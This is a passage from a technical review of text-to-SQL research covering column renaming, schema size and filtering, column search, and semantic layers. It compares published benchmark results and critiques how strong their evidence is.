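The gains were concentrated in the 633 questions that involved a renamed column, where C3 and DIN-SQL improved by about 11 points and MAC-SQL by about 3. MAC-SQL sometimes changed the rest of the query when a column was given a clearer name. After `gf` was renamed `government_form`, for instance, its query no longer counted the forms of government in Africa, although the question asked how many there were.

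### Where renaming helps less

BIRD's schemas were already fairly clear, and EGRefine renamed only 28 of their 798 columns. Accuracy with Qwen3.5-27B rose by 0.2 points for C3, 0.7 for DIN-SQL and 1.2 for MAC-SQL. But on the 126 questions that used a renamed column, only DIN-SQL improved, by 6 points, while C3 and MAC-SQL got worse. The overall gains for those two came from questions that the new names should hardly have affected, which suggests that the gains were due to chance.

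Wang and colleagues also tried the new names on 96 fresh questions, where C3's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 49.0%, a difference of one question. The evidence that the new names help on BIRD is therefore weak, except perhaps for DIN-SQL.

A name can also pass the test and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues list two coded columns from BIRD's banking database among their successes. They renamed `A12` to `population_density` and `A16` to `total_population`. According to BIRD's column descriptions, `A12` is the unemployment rate in 1995 and `A16` is the number of crimes in 1996. Accuracy on the related questions rose from 25% to 50% for `A12` and from 0% to 25% for `A16`, but when few questions use a column, one or two lucky answers can produce a rise like that. A user who then asked for a district's population could get its crime figure, and the column name would make the answer look right. Someone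 who knows the data should check every new name before the view goes into use.

On BEAVER, the benchmark built from private company warehouses, EGRefine renamed none of the 106 columns it had screened. Before any renaming, the three systems answered only 3 to 7 of the 88 questions correctly. They failed mainly at writing long, complex queries, so better names could do little to raise their accuracy. The typical reference query has more than 3,000 characters and four joins. With a different model proposing the names, EGRefine made four changes, and two of the three systems did no better. This test could not distinguish good names from bad ones, so its results are not evidence that BEAVER's names are clear.

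The method also needs questions with reference queries, which a company new to text-to-SQL may not have. *Schema-Refiner* writes the views without them, by inferring each column's meaning from sample values and related columns. On its own altered version of Spider, this raised DIN-SQL's accuracy from 58% to 76% on one set of questions and from 66% to 73% on another. GPT-4.1 both introduced the bad names and inferred the better ones, which may have made the repair easier than it would be on a real database.

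Sample values can mislead too. One employee database had a city column containing "Bristol", "Bath", "Wasps" and "Sale". Because some of these are sports teams, *Schema-Refiner* named the column `employee_team_name`, and questions about employees' cities then failed.

### Designing schemas for language models

Zhang and colleagues argue that database designers should treat ease of use by language models as a goal, alongside the traditional goals of avoiding duplication and keeping data consistent. They propose clearer names, ready-made views for common joins, and smaller groups of related tables. To test these ideas, they merged BIRD's 11 development databases into one schema with 75 tables and left out all column descriptions. The systems could consult half of the questions as past examples and were tested on the other half.

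Renaming alone helped only a little. With a simple text-to-SQL pipeline, it raised accuracy by 0.7 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.1 for GPT-5.4 mini, which is a single question out of 767. On a merged version of Spider, the gains were between 0.6 and 1.0 points. DIN-SQL gained more, about 2.5 points on each benchmark. For GPT-5.4 mini, the ready-made joins raised accuracy much more than the new names did, by 2.7 points on BIRD. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may already cope with some unclear names, although the Spider results show no such trend.

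Poor names aren't always the main obstacle. In BIRD's medical database on thrombosis, 77% of the column names are at the least clear level. Yet all three changes together did not change accuracy there, perhaps because the remaining errors came from medical terms or stored values.

Zhang and colleagues also give two examples of harm from renaming, but the first looks more like a fault in the benchmark. In the first example, the user asks about the district with the second-highest number of crimes in 1995. With the new names, the model ranked districts by `crime_count_95`, while the reference query ranks them by the number of bank accounts dated 1995. In the second, the user asks for a customer's nationality. The model returned the country of the station where the customer made a purchase, and the reference query returns the customer's market segment, neither of which is a nationality.

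Clear names take almost no effort in a new database, and they can include details that would otherwise need documentation. *Schema-Refiner* replaces `salary` with `annual_salary_usd`, which specifies the period and currency, though a column of monthly pay would need converting first. In `orders`, the name `amount_excluding_tax` would make it harder to add up the wrong amounts by accident. A designer could also call the invoice date `revenue_date`, but that would work only if the whole company counted revenue by invoice date, as Finance does. If the sales team counts it by order date, the name would lead them to the wrong column.

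## Does a large schema cause wrong columns, and does showing the model less of it help?

The `orders` table has only two dates and two amounts, so a random choice of one date and one amount would be right one time in four. Real schemas give the model far more to choose from. *CoeusBI* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists one production database with 2,281 tables and about 65,000 columns. At Baidu, the Chinese search company, the views for one line of business average 219 columns, compared with about 5 per table in Spider and 11 in BIRD.

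A common remedy is schema filtering, in which the system passes the model only the part of the schema that seems relevant to the question. This can remove misleading columns, but it can also remove the right one.

### Three effects of size

A large schema may not fit into the prompt. A model's context window is the amount of text it can read at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Eben, Ahmad and Lau (2025) estimate in *RASL* that a company catalogue of 10,000 tables with 50 columns each has more than 500,000 items to list. Whether a schema fits also depends on how much the prompt includes about each column. *A Comparative Evaluation of Schema Subsetting* (Luoma and Kumar, 2026) used databases of up to almost 100,000 columns. A prompt listing only the names from the largest ones took about 384,000 tokens, which GPT-4.1 could read. Adding descriptions and sample values pushed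 the prompt past that model's limit of a million tokens.

A schema that fits in the model's context window can still be too long for the model to use well. Luoma and Kumar point to "context rot", a decline in a model's ability to find and use information as its prompt grows. For example, a model that can find `inv_dt` among four columns may miss it among 50,000.

More columns also mean more near-matches. A large company might have a shipping date and a payment date next to the order date and invoice date, with copies of all four in several tables. Eben and colleagues encountered this problem when they pooled all of Spider's databases and searched them for the tables a question needed. The first five results contained 72% of the needed tables on average, and the first fifteen contained 94%. They attribute the lower figure to tables and columns that overlap heavily between databases. Ten extra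 invoice date columns make a wrong choice much more likely than a thousand unrelated columns would, even though they hardly lengthen the prompt.

Most experiments measure these effects together. BigBird is a partial exception. Luoma and Kumar made it by enlarging BIRD's 11 development databases to thousands of columns each. They had a language model write extra tables on the same subject, but told it not to duplicate existing information, so that the reference queries would stay correct. BigBird therefore tests schema length more than near-matches, and a real warehouse full of similar tables is probably harder.

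### How much do the extra columns cost?

Luoma and Kumar first measured how much a perfect schema filter could improve accuracy. They used the reference queries to identify the tables and columns each question needed, then randomly removed a growing share of the rest from the medium and large SNAILS schemas. Accuracy rose for every model at most of these steps, and it rose sharply once no unneeded columns were left.

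They then compared the full schema with this perfect selection across all their benchmarks. The strongest models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the economy models were GPT-4.1 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite:

| Columns in the schema | Strongest models, full schema | Strongest models, needed columns only | Economy models, full schema | Economy models, needed columns only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
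| under 100 | 58% | 64% | 51% | 59% |
| 100 to 999 | 49% | 53% | 41% | 50% |
| 1,000 to 2,499 | 40% | 48% | 19% | 42% |
| 2,500 to 49,999 | 37% | 45% | 26% | 41% |
| 50,000 to 99,999 | 38% | 66% | 4% | 62% |

The questions differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are fair. With the extra columns, the strongest models scored 4 to 8 points lower on all but the largest schemas, where they scored 28 points lower. Economy models lost 15 points or more on every group above 1,000 columns. Their context windows hold about a million tokens, so the largest schemas should have fit, and dilution or near-matches seem to have caused the fall to 4%. But the largest group includes the SAP database from SNAILS, where most column names are also unclear, so size is not the only cause.

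A perfect selection also reveals part of the answer. If the prompt for the March question contains only `inv_dt` and `amt_net`, the model can't choose `order_dt`, even if it would have used that date for revenue when given the full schema. A real schema filter has to work without the reference query, so the gap is an upper limit on how much one could improve accuracy. Even with only the right columns, the strongest models failed on at least a third of the questions in every group, for reasons such as faulty joins and filter conditions.

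### How filters choose columns

The simplest way to filter a schema is to have a language model do it. The first prompt contains the question and the whole schema, and the model selects the tables and columns to keep. The second prompt contains only those parts of the schema, and the model writes the query from them. DIN-SQL works this way. CHESS prompts the model about each column separately, which took more than five million tokens per question on schemas of 1,000 to 2,499 columns. *Rethinking Schema Linking* (Nahid, Rafiei and colleagues, 2025) has the model select twice, once choosing tables and then columns within them, and once choosing columns and then their tables. The system keeps everything from both lists.

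In another method, the model drafts a query from the full schema. A program then deletes every table and column the draft doesn't use, and the model writes the final query from what remains. This works well if the draft is nearly right. But if the draft for the March question adds up `amt_grs` by `order_dt`, the filter will delete `amt_net` and `inv_dt`, and the model can no longer correct its mistake. *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026) describes a safer version that writes several drafts and keeps every column from any of them. *EviLink* (2026) argues more generally that a question often has several valid queries, so a filter built around one may discard columns that another needs.

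Both methods have to read the whole schema at least once, so they don't help if it is too long for the prompt. Searching by embedding avoids this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The system computes an embedding for each column in advance, usually from its name, table, data type and description. It then computes one for the user's question, ranks the columns by their similarity to it and keeps the top ones. RASL also extracts keywords from the question and searches for each one separately, because a long question may need several kinds of data, which a single embedding can blur together. A language model then picks from the tables the search found.

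All of these depend on names and descriptions, but a system can also find a column by matching the values stored in it. *DeepEye-SQL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects the distinct values in each text column, except identifiers, and computes an embedding for each value. For a question about papers by authors from France, a language model picks out "France" as a likely value, and the system searches every column's values for something similar. It keeps any column with a close enough match, whatever its name. The match also shows the model how the database spells the value, for example "United States" rather than "USA". *Comparison and Analysis of Value Linking in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Koukouvinis, Katsogiannis-Meimarakis and Koutrika, 2026) found that errors in matching values lowered the accuracy of leading systems by up to 64%. Matching values wouldn't help with March revenue, though,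 because `orders` holds only dates and numbers.

DeepEye-SQL combines three of these methods. It asks the model which columns are relevant, takes the columns used in a draft query, and adds columns whose values match the question. It then restores any keys needed to join the chosen tables.

### Exploring in a loop

The filters so far make their selection in one pass. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLink*, use an agent that can notice a gap and go back for more. They illustrate it with a request for the phone numbers of directly funded charter schools that opened after 1 January 2000:

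1. An embedding search on the whole question finds an initial set of columns, including the school's name and phone number. The agent sees these and a list of all the tables, but not the full schema.
2. The agent notices that it has no opening date. It queries the database for columns in the `schools` table whose names start with "open", finds `OpenDate` and adds it.
3. It writes a draft query as a test. The query runs but returns no rows.
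4. The agent concludes that the type of charter funding is missing, runs a new embedding search for that idea and adds the column it finds.
5. The next draft returns results, so the agent stops. If it never reaches this point, the system stops it after ten rounds.

To compare AutoLink with other filters, the researchers measured how often each one kept everything the reference query used. All the filters in this table except the plain embedding search used the same language model, DeepSeek-V3. Spider 2.0-Lite is a 547-question version of Spider 2.0 whose databases average more than 800 columns:

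| Filter | BIRD: nothing missing | BIRD: columns kept | Spider 2.0-Lite: nothing missing | Spider 2.0-Lite: columns kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain embedding search | 35.5% | 36 | 43.6% | 154 |
| MCS-SQL (asks five times) | 85.7% | 8 | 58.9% | 45 |
| SQL-to-Schema (five drafts) | 92.5% | 14 | 64.0% | 49 |
| RSL-SQL (asks and drafts) | 93.3% | 13 | 52.0% | 26 |
| AutoLink | 97.4% | 36 | 91.2% | 159 |

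AutoLink keeps many more columns than most of the other methods, which makes it less likely to miss one it needs. But its exploration clearly helps too, because the plain search kept just as many columns and still missed at least one needed column on more than half the questions. On databases with more than 3,000 columns, AutoLink still found every needed column about 90% of the time, while every other method fell below 40%. Removing the follow-up searches hurt AutoLink most, lowering its score on Spider 2.0-Lite by 6.7 points, compared with 2.4 points for removing the database queries and 1.6 for removing the test drafts.

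The test drafts can't reveal every gap, though. The charter-school draft returned no rows, but a draft that calculated March revenue using `order_dt` would return 550, which looks plausible.

A model can also answer incorrectly when it has every column it needs. AutoLink's selection included every column needed for 91.2% of the Spider 2.0-Lite questions, but a DeepSeek model using that selection answered only 34.9% of the questions correctly.

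### Why one missing column is so costly

If a filter drops `inv_dt` from the schema, the model can use that column only by guessing its name. It is more likely to use the most similar remaining column, `order_dt`, and return a plausible but wrong number, which is the kind of error the filter was meant to prevent.

The risk grows with the number of columns a question needs. If a filter finds each needed column with probability *p*, and the misses are independent of one another, the probability of finding all *n* columns is:

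$$P(\text{all found}) = p^n$$

If a filter finds each column 95% of the time and its misses are independent, it will find all the columns in a six-column query only 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). To find all six 95% of the time, it would have to find each one more than 99% of the time. In practice, misses tend to occur together on hard questions, so the filter may find all six somewhat more often than this calculation predicts.

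A high average can therefore hide many incomplete selections, as *Knapsack Optimization-based Schema Linking for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation* (2025) also warns. For schemas of 100 to 999 columns, Luoma and Kumar found that TA-SQL, which takes columns from a draft query, kept 79% of the needed columns on average but kept every needed table and column for only 57% of questions. RSL-SQL kept them all for 76% of questions. Roughly speaking, a system using RSL-SQL's selections can answer at most 76% of such questions correctly, even if the model makes no other mistakes.

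That limit is approximate. CHESS selected every needed column for 26% of questions on schemas with fewer than 100 columns, yet models using its selections answered 33% to 44% correctly. This can happen because some questions have a second valid query that uses different columns, and because a wrong query sometimes returns the right result. *Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL* (2025) looked only at questions where the filter had missed a column. Between 15% and 40% of the answers were still correct, depending on the dataset, and many of those were right by chance.

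The CHESS figure also shows how much a filter's performance can vary between tests. In the AutoLink comparison, CHESS made a complete selection for 89.7% of BIRD questions, and Luoma and Kumar's small schemas include most of BIRD's databases. A team can't assume a published figure will hold for its own set-up.

### How well does search work on thousands of columns?

*Finding the Right Tables and Columns* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues at Snowflake, 2026) tests search separately from query writing. It turns five text-to-SQL datasets into a benchmark where a search model ranks a database's tables or columns by relevance to a question. The hardest part is LiveSQLBench-Large, which has 332 questions over 18 databases with 971 tables and 17,708 columns.

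The best model there placed 37% of the needed columns in its top 10 on average, compared with 76% of the needed tables. Ordinary keyword search found 5.5% of the columns. A larger selection catches more. One of the strongest models had 28% of all needed columns in its top 10 and about 65% in its top 100, but 5.5% were missing even from its top 1,000.

Zeng and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to column names. Of the needed columns, 71% are named with abbreviations or codes, such as `mtbfh`, which stands for mean time between failures. One question asks about power plants that are offline "more than one day out of every twenty", which shares no word with that name or its full form. Names don't explain all of the difficulty, though. The model with the best overall column score found 26% of the columns with coded names and still only 34% of those named in ordinary words.

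Questions that need many columns are the hardest. Zeng and colleagues trained a small search model for this task, and it found 50% of the columns for the simplest questions and 26% for questions that needed six or more. They had a language model write questions about columns in the target databases without using the columns' names, then trained the search model to match each question to its columns. This training raised its average on LiveSQLBench-Large from 20.5% to 33.5%, close to the averages of models more than ten times its size.

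A company that has example questions with verified queries can train on those instead. *NIFT-SQL* (Rao and Gopinath, 2026) did this for tables, treating three benchmark collections as if they belonged to customers. After training, its method placed every needed table in the top 15 for 69% to 90% of questions, compared with 22% to 41% for ordinary search. A simpler version, trained on only 21 to 69 questions plus some further examples to combine its scores, beat search by 26 to 55 points. On a newer release of BEAVER, the advantage over a plain search model trained on the same examples was less consistent. The plain model did better on real users' questions when both could return 15 tables.

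Better search can raise accuracy only so far. Rao and Gopinath cite a BEAVER experiment in which hints about the right tables, join keys and columns doubled a text-to-SQL system's average accuracy across seven language models, but only from 9.5% to 18.9%.

### Do real filters improve accuracy?

Luoma and Kumar ran the broadest test, using the code of seven published filters on BIRD, SNAILS, Spider 2.0 and BigBird with the same simple prompt for writing the query. Only three of the seven could handle the largest schemas. They also built an eighth filter, SKALPEL, in which a language model describes the things a question mentions and an embedding search compares those descriptions with short descriptions of the tables. SKALPEL keeps whole tables to reduce the risk of losing a column.

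For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, no filter did better than the full schema at any size. The economy models gained from filtering, but only on schemas with more than 1,000 columns:

| Columns in the schema | Full schema | RSL-SQL | DIN-SQL | SKALPEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 100 | 51% | 50% | 48% | 47% |
| 100 to 999 | 41% | 40% | 38% | 41% |
| 1,000 to 2,499 | 19% | 29% | 25% | 19% |
| 2,500 to 49,999 | 26% | 30% | 33% | 25% |
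| 50,000 to 99,999 | 4% | could not run | 27% | 9% |

Luoma and Kumar report that filtering usually causes a loss of 3% to 10% on small schemas, depending on the filter and the model, and that the best gains on large ones are 2% to 7%. Some differences in the table are larger, especially in the last row, where the full schema was almost useless to economy models. The large-schema figures are less certain, because Spider 2.0 and SNAILS have few questions for databases of that size, and the models may have seen the BIRD questions that BigBird is based on in training.

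SKALPEL's results show that avoiding misses isn't enough. SKALPEL made a complete selection for 88% to 98% of questions at every database size, far more than most of the other filters. But in the largest databases it kept two thirds of the columns, which left the model with nearly the same problem as it had without a filter. DIN-SQL kept a tiny fraction of the columns and made a complete selection only 34% of the time, yet it led to three times as many correct answers with the economy models.

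Luoma and Kumar also analysed 183,825 generated queries to see which properties of a selection were associated with correct answers. The strongest predictor by far was the share of the needed columns that the selection included. All else being equal, the odds of a correct answer were about 29 times higher when the selection contained all of them than when it contained none. The odds were lower for larger selections. These are correlations, and both the filter and the model do better on easy questions, so the true effect of a missing column may be smaller.

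*BASE-SQL* (2025) found the same tension on BIRD. Combining several models' table choices raised the share of needed tables found to more than 95%, but accuracy was lower than with one model's choices, apparently because the combined lists contained too many unneeded tables. Giving the model the right tables with all their columns was only about one point less accurate than giving it exactly the right columns. Choosing only tables may therefore be enough in a database like BIRD's, and it would lower the risk of missing a column, but it would help less with Baidu's 219-column views.

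Filtering the schema often uses more tokens than it saves. RSL-SQL used between 4 and 27 times as many tokens as a single prompt with the full schema, and CHESS used at least 263 times as many. DIN-SQL saved tokens only on schemas with more than 1,000 columns.

### The dispute over filtering

The argument about whether to filter the schema at all goes back to *The Death of Schema Linking?* (2024), by Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues. They found that the newest models of the time could pick out the right columns while writing the query, even when the prompt was full of irrelevant ones. A separate filter could only do harm by removing something important, so they skipped filtering whenever the whole schema fit in the context window. But for smaller or older models, they wrote, the gains from filtering often justified the risk.

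Nahid and colleagues replied that the full schema distracts the model and that a better filter would improve accuracy. On BIRD, about 95% of a full schema is irrelevant to a typical question. With three of the four models they tested, their two-way filter kept 91% to 93% of the needed tables and columns, and only 19% to 26% of what it kept was irrelevant. Accuracy rose over the full schema by 5.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and about 3 each for a DeepSeek model and the small Qwen2.5-7B. For the first two, the gain was about half of what a perfect selection of tables and columns would give.

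These results don't contradict Maamari and colleagues, who expected smaller and older models to gain from filtering. They differ from those of Luoma and Kumar, whose economy models gained nothing on small schemas. The filters and models were different, and the two-way filter may be better than the seven in the larger comparison. Five of the top 15 systems on the BIRD leaderboard in June 2025 used some form of filtering, but those systems have many other parts, so their rank doesn't show that the filter helps.

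The evidence favours giving the strongest models the whole schema if it fits in the context window. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are now well behind the leading models, which probably handle long schemas even better. Filtering the schema is still useful for saving money, since few companies would want to pay for 384,000 tokens each time an employee asks a question.

The experiments provide less evidence about near-matches. A filter that compares columns with the question cannot easily choose between `inv_dt` and `order_dt`, because both look relevant to "revenue in March". A loose filter would keep both and leave the choice to the model, while a strict one might keep only the wrong column. A data team can remove outdated copies and abandoned tables from what the model sees, whatever the question, which no automatic filter in these studies does.

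### Coding agents and designed pipelines

A coding agent makes the choice between full and filtered schemas less important, because it can explore the schema itself without a separately designed filter. Patel and colleagues classified failures and also tested whether Codex does better than a pipeline designed by people, using the same three OpenAI models for both.

On TAG-Bench, the designed system was based on Agentar-Scale-SQL, which ranked among the best on BIRD. With o3, the oldest model, the designed system was more accurate than the coding agent and used fewer tokens. With the newer models, the coding agent was more accurate and used fewer tokens. On DAB, where tasks take several steps, the designed system was DeepEye, which plans a workflow, runs it and repairs it, and is separate from DeepEye-SQL. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the coding agent was clearly more accurate than the designed system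 on both benchmarks.

The TAG-Bench result is weaker than it looks because Patel and colleagues tested an approximation of Agentar-Scale-SQL, whose full code isn't public. They built it from the published prompt and added one round of correction. Their version lacks the original's multiple query generators and the component that selects the best query, so the complete system might have done better. The test also used only 60 questions. Because the approximation received the full schema, the test compares fixed steps with free exploration and doesn't show what a good schema filter would have added.

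Newer models also explore more efficiently. On DAB, GPT-5.6 Sol needed about a quarter as many rounds of action per question as o3, mainly because it ran fewer analytical queries and spent less time checking and repairing its work. Much of the remaining work was still looking through the schema and the data. The agent starts this search afresh for each question, so if two employees ask about revenue on the same day, it searches twice.

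## How much do descriptions and business definitions help?

If someone writes down a definition of "revenue", an agent doesn't have to work it out again for each question. Without that definition, the agent may get it wrong every time, because some of the information it needs is not in the database. For example, column names and stored values don't show which of two similar tables the company treats as authoritative, or whether an "active customer" is anyone with an account or only someone who bought something this year. Anthropic's data team lists the decisions behind "active users": which actions count as activity, whether to include fraudulent users, and how far back to look.

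Units and required filters cause the same trouble. A column called `weight` could hold kilograms or pounds. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) gives an example from a reporting database for car dealers, where "service revenue" includes only closed repair orders, retail customers, posted lines and active dealers. A user who asks "What was service revenue last month?" mentions none of these conditions, and a query without them still runs but returns a total that is too high.

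### Five ways to supply the missing information

Here is what five common remedies might contain for the `orders` table:

| Remedy | Example for `orders` | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Column descriptions | `inv_dt` is the date the company sent the invoice; `amt_net` excludes sales tax | which date Finance uses for revenue |
| Sample values | a few rows, in which `amt_grs` is always 20% above `amt_net` | the currency, and which date to use |
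| Past queries | Finance's monthly report, which adds up `amt_net` by `inv_dt` | whether a sales report that uses `order_dt` is a better precedent |
| Semantic layer | revenue is the sum of `amt_net`, by `inv_dt` | any term that nobody has defined |
| Notes an agent writes for itself | "Finance corrected me: use the invoice date for revenue" | whether the note is still true |

Descriptions and sample values show what each column holds. The other three can link the word "revenue" to particular columns, which is the step the model gets wrong.

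An entry in a semantic layer might look like this:

```yaml
metric: revenue
definition: net value of orders invoiced in the period, excluding tax
table: orders
formula: SUM(amt_net)
date: inv_dt
```

A company can use this entry in two ways. It can put the text in the prompt and let the model write the SQL, but then the model has to follow the definition correctly. Or it can have the model pick only the metric, `revenue`, and the period, March 2026, and have an ordinary program write the query. The program always reads `amt_net` and `inv_dt` for `revenue`, so the manager gets 350 whenever the model picks the right metric and period. The model can still pick the wrong metric, for instance if the sales team has its own entry called `sales_value`, and the program can't answer questions about undefined terms.

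### Column descriptions

Bouattour, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, tested descriptions on Intel's telemetry, the usage data that computers send back to the company. They took 30 SQL queries from the logs of Intel's experts, who then wrote the question that each query answers. GPT-4.1 answered these questions from a sample of 25 tables. When the prompt contained only the tables each question needed, the model got 43.3% right. Adding table and column descriptions from Intel's data dictionary raised this to 56.7%, a larger gain than any other single addition produced.

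Descriptions worked much better when combined with example questions and their queries, reaching 83.3% accuracy. Adding a check for malformed SQL raised accuracy to 90%. In a harder version of the test, where a search picked the ten most likely tables for each question, descriptions raised accuracy from 43.3% to 63.3%, while examples alone had no effect.

With 30 questions and an older model, the gains from descriptions alone are four and six extra correct answers. But dbt Labs' *Semantic Layer as the Data Interface for LLMs* describes an early test of the company's own product in which the model went from never answering several questions correctly to always doing so after a single description was added.

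### Are well-named tables enough?

MotherDuck, which sells a cloud data warehouse, argues that most companies need far less than this. MotherDuck's *Does "AI-Ready Data" simply mean "Good Data Modeling"?* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash answered about 95% of a set of BIRD questions correctly from the schema alone. It concludes that clear names and simple joins serve the same purpose as a semantic layer.

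The 95% depends heavily on how MotherDuck scored the answers. It tuned its scoring rules on 151 questions and kept 349 for the final test, which it ran on two of the models:

| Scoring rule | Correct on the 349 test questions |
|---|---|
| Same result as BIRD's reference query | 58.2% |
| Also allowing extra columns, duplicate rows and rounding | 65.5% |
| Also allowing answers that a language model judged acceptable | 94.4% |

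The strict score is probably too low, since some of BIRD's reference queries are wrong. But almost 29 points of the final score come from the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the two models tested. It accepted some answers with missing rows, some with extra rows, and a few that were empty, because it considered the query's logic defensible. Counting March revenue by order date is also defensible, so a judge that didn't know Finance's definition could easily accept 550. The 95% is therefore weak evidence that the models picked the right column when two were plausible.

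MotherDuck also ran the questions with a comment on every column. By the same lenient standard, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on the first set and 0.2 on the second, but the effect varied by database. Comments raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the hardest database, `debit_card_specializing`, and lowered it by 2.9 on a California schools database, where the names are clear. Those two figures are rough because each database has only a few dozen questions, but they fit the Intel result that descriptions help most where the names are obscure.

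BIRD's databases are also small, with an average of 7 tables and a maximum of 13. In *The 7-Table Fallacy*, axiussdc accepts the result for databases like these but disputes that it applies to those of large companies.

MotherDuck's next test, reported in *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers*, partly supported the critics. It used DABStep, a set of questions about card payments. The tables are simple, but a single payment can match many fee rules, all of which apply and add up. Column names help little here. Searching the manual for relevant passages gave 88% accuracy, and putting everything into the prompt, with comments and ready-made views in the database, gave 93%. MotherDuck then moved the rules into a set of short texts arranged by topic. The agent reads a list of topics, then one-line summaries, then the full text of the entries it picks. With this version, the agent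 answered all 445 questions correctly.

MotherDuck reached 100% by having a stronger model read the failures and revise the texts until none were left, so the score shows only how well the texts fit those 445 questions. MotherDuck had also removed five questions whose official answers it considered wrong. Although the company had argued against semantic layers, it had now built one in plain text, for data whose rules no column name could express.

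### What dbt Labs found

In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) argue for a formal semantic layer. They work for dbt Labs, which sells one. They asked two models 11 questions about an insurance database, 20 times each, and compared two methods. In the first, the model wrote SQL from the full schema. In the second, it picked metrics from dbt's semantic layer, and dbt's software wrote the query. Answers had to match a known correct result (dbt Labs, *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*), a stricter test than MotherDuck's judge.

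| Method | Model | Original tables | With three extra tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the SQL | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.5% | 90.0% |
| Model writes the SQL | GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.5% | 84.1% |
| Semantic layer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% | 98.2% |
| Semantic layer | GPT-5.3 Codex | 72.7% | 100% |

On the original tables, the semantic layer answered eight questions correctly every time and could not answer the other three, which needed more joins than the software allows. Both methods improved after a language model designed three extra tables that combined existing ones. Model-written SQL became 20 to 25 points more accurate, which left the semantic layer 8 to 16 points ahead. So dbt's figures support MotherDuck's case for well-designed tables almost as much as they support dbt's own product.

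The test is also very narrow. The extra tables were made to fit the 11 questions, and asking each one 20 times measures consistency, not the range of questions the layer can handle. In *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, Muller-Molina (2026) got all 220 answers right with a rival product that gathers most of its metadata automatically. Because both products scored perfectly, the test can't show which is better.

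Ganz and Perigaud's strongest argument for a semantic layer is that users get an error message when a question falls outside it, whereas a model writing its own SQL returns a plausible wrong number. That is an advantage for a figure going to a board meeting. But in a preliminary run, Claude Opus 4.6 still failed on about one in eight attempts at questions the layer could answer.

### Definitions, checks and query-writing software

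The dbt test compares using both the definitions and the software that writes the query with using neither. Other experiments separate their effects.

The simplest test, described in Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable*, added only text and used 100 questions about retail data. Cube also sells a semantic layer. According to Pillai's summary, a handwritten 4 KB document (about two pages) raised the accuracy of three leading models by 17 to 23 points and left them almost equally accurate.

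Pillai compared four systems, all using Claude Opus 4.8. The first had only the schema, the second had table and column descriptions found by keyword search, and the third had approved definitions of each metric. The fourth, GROUND, had those definitions, approved joins and the user's access limits. It also had a program that checked each query against the rules and sent back any that broke one.

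| System | Synthetic data: correct | Synthetic data: required filter missing | Real data: correct | Real data: required filter missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 0% | 78% | 65% | 73% |
| Retrieved descriptions | 0% | 53% | 62% | 63% |
| Definitions | 50% | 0% | 68% | 0% |
| GROUND | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The synthetic data imitates a car dealer's records. The zeros there are less striking than they look, because nearly every answer depended on filters that the first two systems had no information about. Pillai also generated most of the reference queries from the same definitions that GROUND used. The second test is fairer because it uses real US vehicle-safety complaints and 40 handwritten reference queries.

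In both tests, the model stopped leaving out filters when it was given definitions. On the real data, this raised accuracy by only three points, so the missing filters had often made no difference to the result. Most of the gap between the definitions-only system and GROUND probably comes from access limits. Only GROUND had those limits in its prompt, and about a third of the definitions-only system's queries returned data the user was not allowed to see.

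Pillai credits the checks for GROUND's perfect record on filters and access. But on the synthetic data, only 9 of 82 queries needed a second attempt, which suggests that most of the improvement came from telling the model the rules. The checks still matter for the rest, since they catch a missing filter whichever model wrote the query. The choice of model also affected accuracy. With GROUND's full set of rules, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 97% of the real-data questions correctly in a later run, while Llama 3.3, an older open model, answered 75%. GROUND used about five times as many tokens as the schema-only system.

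Khoeurn and colleagues compared two versions of a query-writing agent on 332 tasks from Spider 2.0-Lite. In both, the agent could see a list of business terms but not the real tables and columns. In one version, it sent a request in business terms to a translator, which returned SQL. In the other, it used a simple lookup to find the table and column matching a business term, then wrote all the SQL itself.

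The lookup did better in all eight combinations of model and database, and the difference was statistically significant in six. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it raised accuracy from 80.0% to 88.4% on one group of tasks and from 64.8% to 83.1% on the other. Both versions revealed about the same share of the needed columns, so the lookup's advantage did not come from showing more of the schema. The translator couldn't express every query, and the agent used up its turns on partial queries before writing the final one itself.

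This is the opposite of the dbt result, probably because of coverage. Once the extra tables were added, dbt's software could handle every question in that test, whereas the Spider tasks go well beyond any fixed list of metrics. A company could sensibly use ready-made queries for its standard figures and a lookup for everything else. MotherDuck reports a smaller difference in the same direction as the Spider result. On about 400 DABStep questions not used to build either version, an agent with example SQL in its context answered everything correctly, while one using Malloy, a formal language for semantic models, reached 95% at best.

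### When a strong agent trusts the description too much

In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,514 tasks that draw on files, databases, documents and the web. GPT-5.5 had written a semantic layer in advance, describing each source, its units and typical values, and how it joined to other sources. The layer contained no answers, and the prompt told the agents to verify its contents.

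The effect depended on how a model behaved without the layer:

| Usual behaviour | Models | Change in accuracy with the layer | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates thoroughly | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | -0.4 points | 1.9 times |
| Often answers without looking | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | +3.0 points | 1.4 times |
| Gives up early | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | +4.6 points | 1.1 times |

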